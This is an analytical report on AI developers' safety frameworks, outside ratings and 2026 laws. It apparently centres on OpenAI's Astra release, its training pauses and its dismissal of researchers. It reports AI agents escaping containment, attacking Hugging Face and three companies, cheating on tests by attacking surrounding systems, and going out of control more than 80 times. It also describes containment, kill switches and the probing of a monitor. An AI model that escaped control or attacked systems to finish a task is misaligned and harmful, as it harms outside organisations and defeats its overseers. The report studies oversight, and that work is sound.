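On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In case Astra had seen some of this material in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

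OpenAI deserves some credit for this rating. The Critical definition refers to "many" well-defended critical systems, but the expert trials OpenAI described cover one browser and one operating system. A company trying to avoid the strictest category could have argued that its evidence fell short.

Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first warning. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, called Astra the most capable model OpenAI had broadly deployed. The company has since logged changes to the model's system card by date. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI (2026) noted that it had updated some alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions.

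The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI judged that Astra's did. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added filters outside the model, applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

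Those outer layers matter because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, someone who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a watchful company would probably ban the account first, but the calculation shows why refusals alone would not have been enough.

OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model faces very hard tasks and can cheat by attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about situations OpenAI has not anticipated, because OpenAI already knew what this kind of failure looked like and had paid special attention to training Astra to respect security restrictions.

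OpenAI applied Critical, its most serious category, for the first time without having told the public what the category required. Readers could see what OpenAI had done to protect Astra, but they had no published standard to compare it with. OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before this point, though it had not promised to, and *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. OpenAI had published a companion document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026, but its purpose was to explain how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

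### The second pause and the November rules

On 20 September, 17 days after Astra's release, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. The pause lasted until 1 October. It was slightly shorter than the summer pause but broader, since it covered evaluation as well as training.

The framework does not specify what to do when a model reaches the internet, so OpenAI chose the scope and length of the pause itself. Whether it had to pause at all depends on how capable the research model was. If the model was as capable as Astra, OpenAI had to protect it adequately during development, and could hardly claim to be doing so while the model's containment was failing. If the model was less capable, OpenAI did more than the framework required.

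The episode also casts doubt on the repairs OpenAI described in August, when it said it had designed its new network controls so that a single break-in would not give access to the internet. Either some research was not yet running under those controls, or the controls were not good enough.

During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework for these practices. OpenAI had restarted its own largest run a month earlier.

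OpenAI set out the resulting rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Frontier models are trained without a live internet connection, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to search continually for ways out of the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. On 9 November, OpenAI had announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, which it lists on its *Safety* page.

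This is a large improvement on the August procedure. Under that procedure, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to stop the job unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A capable model can do a great deal in an hour. However, the 35 seconds start only when a person or system gives the order, so the real delay still depends on how quickly OpenAI notices a problem. Training offline may be the more important rule, because it protects outsiders even when the monitors miss something.

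The framework already demanded part of what the November rules contain. It had required adequate protection for Critical models during development since April 2025, and OpenAI was now describing what that protection consisted of. But OpenAI worked out much of the detail after accidents, and it published the result in a post instead of a new version of the framework. The framework requires the Safety Advisory Group to review proposed changes to it and make a recommendation, while readers have no similar assurance that a post gets such a review.

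OpenAI explained the rules as defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that one failure does not lead to disaster. It has also quoted its chief scientist's call for "extreme caution" and said, in the same statement, that it will promote shared international methods for "determining when and how development should slow or stop". Such methods would be useful, since OpenAI decided on both training pauses in 2026 by itself, after its containment had already failed.

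### The dismissed researchers

The framework relies partly on employees to notice violations. Any employee can raise a concern about a violation and ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's advice. On 9 October 2026, eight days after the second pause ended, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

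The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accused the three researchers of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with the outside evaluator METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

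Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to share information with an outside evaluator can easily break a rule about sensitive information, especially if the rule is vague or managers have tolerated exceptions. A company with models as good at hacking as Astra also has good reasons to control technical details. The timing of the dismissals, so soon after the pause, isn't enough to show whether they were fair. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what the researchers passed on, what permission they had and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

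Whoever is right, other researchers will probably say less to evaluators if they can't tell which conversations might get them fired, and the most cautious will stop talking first. That would weaken outside testing, because an evaluator who sees only the official results may not learn that a test was rushed or that a researcher disagreed with its interpretation. OpenAI already controls much of this testing, since it decides which models warrant an outside evaluation.

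Employees are still among the best checks on a company's promises, because they know about a failed safeguard weeks before the public does and can compare what the company announces with what it did. But OpenAI's employees depend on the company for their jobs, and the framework routes their complaints back to the company, although California law now adds some protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI could strengthen this check by publishing what its staff may tell evaluators, how many concerns they raise each year and what happens as a result. Another way is to give outside evaluators permanent access, as Anthropic decided to do in September, so that they rely less on what employees dare to tell them.

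## How outside assessors rate the large developers

Google ranks third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, in the latest broad comparison of AI developers' safety practices. It has done worse in a rating of its written commitments alone. These ratings measure different things, so the first step is to compare the developers' own frameworks.

The entries below for Microsoft and Amazon follow METR's December 2025 comparison. The xAI (now SpaceXAI) framework was the one that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assessed in June 2026.

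| Developer | Framework | Severe risks covered | Does it promise to stop development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | No procedure for a halt |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry, hacking, self-improvement | Yes, at the Critical level, until it has specified safeguards |
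| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated AI research | Only a delay, in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, loss of control | Less clearly than before |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | No, only conditions for holding back a release |
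| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, as of December 2025 | CBRN weapons, hacking, advanced autonomy | Yes |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, as of December 2025 | CBRN weapons, hacking, automated AI research | No, only conditions for holding back a release |

The rules for internal deployment are more limited. Google's safeguards cover high-risk internal uses, but only for AI research and misalignment. OpenAI requires protection for Critical models while they are still in development, and Anthropic monitors its own use of AI in research. Meta promises to regularly assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to send the authorities a summary "as appropriate".

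Outside review also varies by company. Anthropic commissions a yearly check that it followed its own procedures, and OpenAI requires independent security audits for High models. The Future of Life Institute found no audit of any kind in the frameworks of Google, Meta or xAI. Outside audits may soon be mandatory. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

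### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta renamed and rewrote its framework in April 2026. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), it called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous", and the new version is more rigorous in one important respect. A model met the old thresholds only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so one that merely matched a rival's model might never have met them. Under the new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model meets the threshold if it would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. Meta also added loss of control as a risk and promised a report on each major release, with an explanation of any redactions.

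Meta loosened its promise to stop. In the old framework, as METR quotes it, Meta said that if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development" and take a set of listed measures. The new version of that sentence mentions only the measures. Elsewhere Meta writes that it would develop or deploy a dangerous model "when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated", which implies that it would wait but does not promise it. Meta assigns the release decision to the Chief AI Officer or to the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to that officer, while Google does not name who decides.

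xAI was late with its framework. It published a draft in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but May passed without one, and the finished document is dated 20 August. That document has more numbers in it than most. xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and sets numerical limits for some test results. However, the Future of Life Institute found that these limits were not tied to particular threats or safeguards, and that xAI did not say who decides on a release. xAI's explanation for not treating a bad result as an automatic stop is that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that one benchmark identifies. This is reasonable as far as it goes, since any single test can mislead. But somebody still has to weigh the benefits against the risks, and xAI doesn't say who.

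Microsoft grades each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical. In a passage METR quotes, Microsoft says it describes these levels in words instead of figures because words "offer important flexibility" while the science is young. Amazon has a single threshold for each risk and promises safeguards once a model crosses it. Both companies get less scrutiny than the others. The Future of Life Institute, which selects developers mainly by how capable their models are, grades neither, so they get less coverage below.

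### Scoring what companies wrote

METR records which of nine elements, such as capability thresholds or conditions for halting a release, each of the twelve published frameworks contains, but does not grade them. This shows what companies have put in writing, but a framework can be credited with an element for either a detailed procedure or a single vague sentence. METR is also involved in what it assesses. It introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and it says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models for its research.

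Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies much more severely. They work, or worked at the time, for SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management. They turned practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance into 65 weighted criteria and gave each company a percentage on each. Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

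One of the 65 criteria is whether the framework gives a senior executive specific responsibility for risk. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Officer in some detail and scored 75%. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 mention a similar role without describing it properly, and scored 25%. The median score was zero. If all the criteria counted equally, Anthropic's 75% would add just over one percentage point to its total, so a company needs many specific commitments to score well. Google could quickly earn these points by naming an official and listing the official's powers.

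The method's weakness is that a company can earn points without behaving differently. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and that a company may not do what it has written. They also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

The assessors combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion into an imaginary company, which scored 54%, three times the median. A developer can't easily argue that a commitment is impossible when a competitor has already made it. The gap was widest in governance, where the imaginary company scored 75% and the median was 20%. Companies can copy governance practices from other industries, but nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks.

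METR found some provision for accountability in all twelve frameworks, while Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve a zero for internal audit. These findings can both be right, because METR checked whether a company had written anything on the subject and Stelling and colleagues looked for particular mechanisms.

The assessors also found that most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks nobody has thought of yet. This matters because an accident may fit none of the categories in a company's framework, as happened at Google when Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May 2026.

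### Scoring what companies disclose

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) uses a rubric based on the eight White House commitments to score the publicly disclosed behaviour of the 16 companies that had made them by then. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 received zero.

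The 11 companies that scored zero may still protect their weights, because a company with excellent security that says nothing about it gets the same score as a company with none. However, companies could publish an auditor's conclusion without describing their defences, and they made the promise publicly.

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers at Stanford and other universities scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models, including how they built them and what effects the models have. The average score was 40 out of 100, well below the year before (Stanford University, 2025). Part of the fall may be because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies.

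Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave Google no points for disclosing basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Five other companies, including OpenAI, Amazon and xAI, also received none. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* lists Google among ten companies that disclose nothing about the energy use, carbon emissions or water use involved in building their models.

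Google can't attribute this result to researchers overlooking its documents. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists Google among seven companies that submitted their own reports, and the researchers also gave companies a chance to clarify their practices. They assessed Gemini 2.5, though, so the result doesn't reflect the longer safety reports Google has published since.

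Developers that rate well on transparency don't necessarily rate well on safety. The five developers in the index with open models, which anyone can download, outscored the other eight in every area. But Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open models came out worst in a new test of how safely AI behaves as an agent. Outsiders can learn more about an open model, but its developer has less control over how people use it.

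### Grading the whole company

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes an index that rates companies on what they say, disclose and do. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. Not every expert graded every area, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator.

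| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

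The grades follow the American university scale, on which a B is worth 3.0, a C 2.0 and a D 1.0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3. Google's six grades are therefore worth 2.3, 2.0, 2.0, 1.0, 1.7 and 2.7, which average 1.95. The published score is slightly higher, at 2.01, presumably because the institute averages the experts' marks before converting them to letters.

All six areas count equally, so Google's B- for sharing information makes up for much of its D for existential safety (having a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities). Someone who cares mainly about catastrophe might object to the equal weighting. But different weights would not help Google much against OpenAI, because Google's published letter grade is no higher than OpenAI's in any area.

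Google matches OpenAI in three areas and scores one step lower in the other three. On frameworks, the experts complained that Google has no clear decision-maker and no audit. On governance, they cited complaints of retaliation and staff dissent over military contracts. On existential safety, they found no explicit strategy at Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. Companies have received low marks in this area before. When the previous edition came out, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) that reviewers had found it "jarring" that companies pursuing superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely.

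The experts credited Google for its testing, its watermarks on AI-generated content and the wider coverage of its framework. They also noticed a gap between what Demis Hassabis says in public about the risks of AI and how Google behaves when governments propose rules, and called the company "largely uncooperative on policy".

Meta's results show that an index covering conduct can reveal problems that a comparison of documents would miss. Meta's written policy on whistleblowers is reasonable, and its framework promises to protect staff who report problems. The experts still marked Meta down because it had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company.

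Most news coverage focused on another finding. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. This is plainly true of Anthropic. It is less fair to OpenAI, whose framework still calls for a halt at the Critical level. But the reviewer who criticised OpenAI pointed to a loophole that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model.

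The institute also has interests of its own. Of the ten indicators for information sharing, one rewards companies for answering the institute's survey, and another for endorsing a statement it organised against building superintelligence. This year, for the first time, xAI did not answer the survey, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Not answering would have counted against it, but probably wasn't the main reason for the fall, given its failing grades for governance and current harms.

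Small differences in the scores don't mean much. OpenAI's lead over Google is 0.27 points, less than the gap between a C and a C+. The Future of Life Institute even gives OpenAI a C in its results table and a C+ in the text beside it.

The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect OpenAI's release of a Critical model and its two training pauses, or Google's transfer of its responsibility team, its confirmation of the break-ins and its long report on Gemini 4 Argon. Some of these would count in Google's favour and some against it, and the next edition could well change the ranking.

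### Why Google does worse on paper

SaferAI rated companies' frameworks in July 2025. On its scale, zero means that a framework doesn't mention a practice and 100% means exemplary measures, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Google had dropped since the previous ratings in October 2024, and OpenAI had overtaken it.

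Google was therefore behind Meta in that rating, though it is far ahead in the institute's index. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, explained that Google does some good safety research but makes few solid commitments in its policies. The institute's grades fit that explanation. Google leads Meta by only one step on safety frameworks, the smallest gap between them, but is well ahead on testing and disclosure.

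The two ratings are not fully independent, though. SaferAI gave the institute its list of framework indicators and its underlying evidence, and the institute's experts then did their own grading. When both find Google's framework vague, their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they had worked separately.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind told the *Guardian* that the ratings published that month did not take all of its safety work into account. This is a fair objection to a rating of documents, which excludes research and any careful testing that the framework didn't promise. It is much less convincing against the institute's index, which includes research, outside testing and watermarks and still ranks Google third. Google also answered the institute's latest survey, so it had a chance to report work missing from the public record.

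Microsoft's case for flexible wording is a better challenge to the assessors. Stelling and colleagues want measurable thresholds, but a precise threshold based on a poor test can be worse than an honest description. xAI's figures, for example, are easy to check but are a poor measure of danger. Google could accept this argument and still improve its score, because its lowest marks are largely for things that need no new science, such as saying who can stop a release and letting an auditor check that it followed its own rules.

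Assessors with inside access can learn things that none of these ratings would reveal. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents internally, and had found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic has the best grades of any developer, but nobody could have found these vulnerabilities by reading its policy.

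## When voluntary promises become legal duties

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies still decide where to set their thresholds and which safeguards to use. New York, Illinois and the European Union have taken similar approaches. State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI under much older laws against misleading the public, which can cover promises that the new laws leave out.

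### What the new laws require

California's law, SB 53, puts most of its duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Each company must explain in its framework how it tests for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using models internally. By the day it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played.

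A company can still change its framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. This should reduce unexplained revisions like those Zhu counted, although even a weak justification would meet the requirement.

If a company breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same penalty applies to a materially false statement about whether the company is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

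| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Legal duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| What companies publish | The framework, and a report on each new model by release day | The framework, with transparency duties close to California's | Summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to reduce risk; regulators get fuller versions |
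| Deadline for reporting a serious incident to the authorities | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Financial regulator and attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

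New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make further rules, so New York may be able to tighten the details without passing another law. Davis Polk, another law firm, says the attorney general can also enforce some of the duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, while other summaries give a higher maximum for repeat violations.

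Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027. It broadly resembles the other two state laws but goes further on outside checks. Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The requirement will apply to Google, whose framework doesn't mention audits.

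The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's binding requirements for the most capable models. A company that follows the code must write a safety framework, carry it out, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model. If it breaks its framework, it loses its main evidence of compliance, and the Commission can then fine it under the Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to demonstrate compliance some other way.

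For a company with $100 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is $3 billion, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. California's legislators originally proposed $10 million. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists this cut among several late concessions, along with the good-faith exception and a narrower definition of some reportable incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the result a "very light-touch approach".

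### What California's law would have changed

SB 53 would have required Google to publish a safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro sooner than it did, which was 22 days after the model's release. Google could hardly have avoided the deadline by calling the release experimental. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. That exception doesn't plausibly cover a chatbot open to hundreds of millions of people.

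Google published its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon 13 days after security specialists got the model, and whether that was late is harder to judge. If the specialists were mainly evaluating Argon, the report was on time. But Google promoted the programme as a way to find flaws in other people's software, which sounds more like ordinary use. If it was ordinary use, Google owed the public at least a short summary of its risk assessments on the day the specialists got access.

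The law does much less about accidents in testing. Most types of incident are reportable only if they involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 triggered no duty under SB 53. Gemini's three break-ins, which did no damage, presumably didn't either.

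Military uses are largely outside the law as well. SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so it would do little to restrict the Pentagon's use of Gemini.

SB 53's new protection for whistleblowers is stronger. It covers employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, who may report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the permitted recipients don't include outside evaluators such as METR, so the new protection probably doesn't cover a researcher who tells METR more than the company allows. This gap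 matters after OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken its framework, and therefore SB 53, came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* described it as the first launch the company was treating as High for cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

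Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating for cybersecurity calls for protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the required safeguards. Since SB 53 requires a company to comply with its framework, such a release would also violate state law.

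OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that, according to the company, the extra safeguards were needed only when a High cyber rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that the model lacked this ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

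The autonomy condition makes some sense, since a model that soon gets stuck without human help can do less damage by misbehaving. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI assumed the model might be High at hacking because it couldn't be sure, but it didn't make the same assumption about autonomy. Doing so would have triggered more safeguards.

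If OpenAI materially changed its rule rather than clarifying it, the law required a new version of the framework and a published justification within 30 days. In September 2026 OpenAI was still directing readers to the April 2025 version. Nathan Calvin, of the campaign group Encode, said the original wording did not look ambiguous to him. Even if it was ambiguous, the good-faith exception wouldn't excuse a failure to comply, because it covers only what a company states about its compliance.

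California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty over the release has become public. The case therefore did not settle the main question of how far a company may interpret its own framework after releasing a model. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

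After the Hugging Face attack, Johnston and Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the models involved seemed to meet OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, which would have required a halt. But OpenAI assigns the ratings itself, and SB 53 doesn't give that job to an outside body.

### One document or two

Once a framework is legally binding, a company has a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic and OpenAI responded by writing separate compliance documents. When Anthropic introduced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it said the new document was for complying with California's law. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what Anthropic considered good practice, even where that differed from the law or went beyond it. OpenAI published its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026.

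Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the framework required by law lets a company set ambitious goals without risking a fine every time it falls short. If it did risk fines, its lawyers might delete the most demanding promises. But when the two are separate, those promises may have no more legal force than before. Anthropic, for example, could argue that a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy is not a breach of the framework it wrote for California.

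That argument might fail because SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, which are documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk, and the Responsible Scaling Policy contains many of these. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages such risks, whichever document they appear in. If Anthropic falsely told the public that it was following its voluntary policy, the attorney general could still act.

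Google uses its Frontier Safety Framework as both its voluntary policy and its legal compliance document, so readers don't have to work out which of two documents is binding. Google probably also has less need for a second document, because the framework contains relatively few firm duties it could break. Using one document makes every firm promise in it enforceable, but also gives Google a legal reason not to add more. If it named the person who can block a release, for example, it would have to let that person decide every time.

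### Suits over what OpenAI told the public

Consumer protection law covers voluntary promises too. A company that describes its product as safe can be liable if the description misleads people, even if nothing required the company to make it. Florida sued OpenAI on this basis in June 2026. The state's attorney general alleges that the company misrepresented ChatGPT, and that the consequences included suicides, help for mass shooters and addiction among minors.

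Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

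Good protections are a partial defence at best, because a company can lead its industry and still overstate how safe its product is. But the states will have to identify claims specific enough to be false. American courts generally treat vague boasts as "puffery" that no reasonable customer relies on. Google's "bold and responsible" would probably count as puffery. Helen King's statement that Google "would not be launching" a model that reached a critical level without safeguards is much easier to disprove. Consumer law therefore gives companies a reason to be vague, which is a good argument for laws like SB 53 that make them publish something more precise.

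California's own suit, filed on 16 November, is about safety in testing. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and several colleagues had already written to OpenAI, complaining that the company never confirmed that its "isolated" test environment was actually isolated. California announced that it had demanded information from OpenAI and was monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

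The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by handing over little more than blog posts and redacted messages.

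OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It objected that California was singling it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab". Google, Anthropic and Meta have had similar incidents. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out may be fair, but it doesn't answer the allegation that the company misled people.

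The complaint's title page cites unfair competition and public nuisance law but not SB 53. The older laws fit the case better because they don't require a catastrophe, and they let the state ask a court to order changes to OpenAI's testing. The fine is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, the fines for 400 customers would match SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation.

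Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' own warnings against them, including a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The groups argue that companies that admit they can't reliably control their models should not build more powerful ones. One obstacle is that private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property. The suit could also discourage companies from publishing candid warnings if those warnings become evidence in court.

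### What companies ask of lawmakers

Google says AI is too important not to regulate, but it has usually asked for lighter rules than the strictest proposed. It opposed SB 1047, a tougher California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. In its March 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, it asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models and argued that developers should not be held responsible for misuse they have little ability to see or control. It signed the EU code that summer but warned that European rules could slow AI development.

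A firm can hold these positions and still want regulation. Complying with fifty different state laws would be a nuisance, and a single federal law could be stricter than any of them. But Congress has not passed one, and overriding state laws before it does would leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

OpenAI has changed its position more visibly. In August 2025 it asked California to treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final version of SB 53 allows a similar form of compliance only for incident reporting, and only where the federal standard is at least as strict. A year later, after the Hugging Face attack, Constantin reported that OpenAI wanted California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could break through another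 organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law.

This proposal was useful and would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But it was narrow, and OpenAI made it when stricter rules were already likely. Anthropic has a more consistent record here because it endorsed SB 53 before the bill passed.

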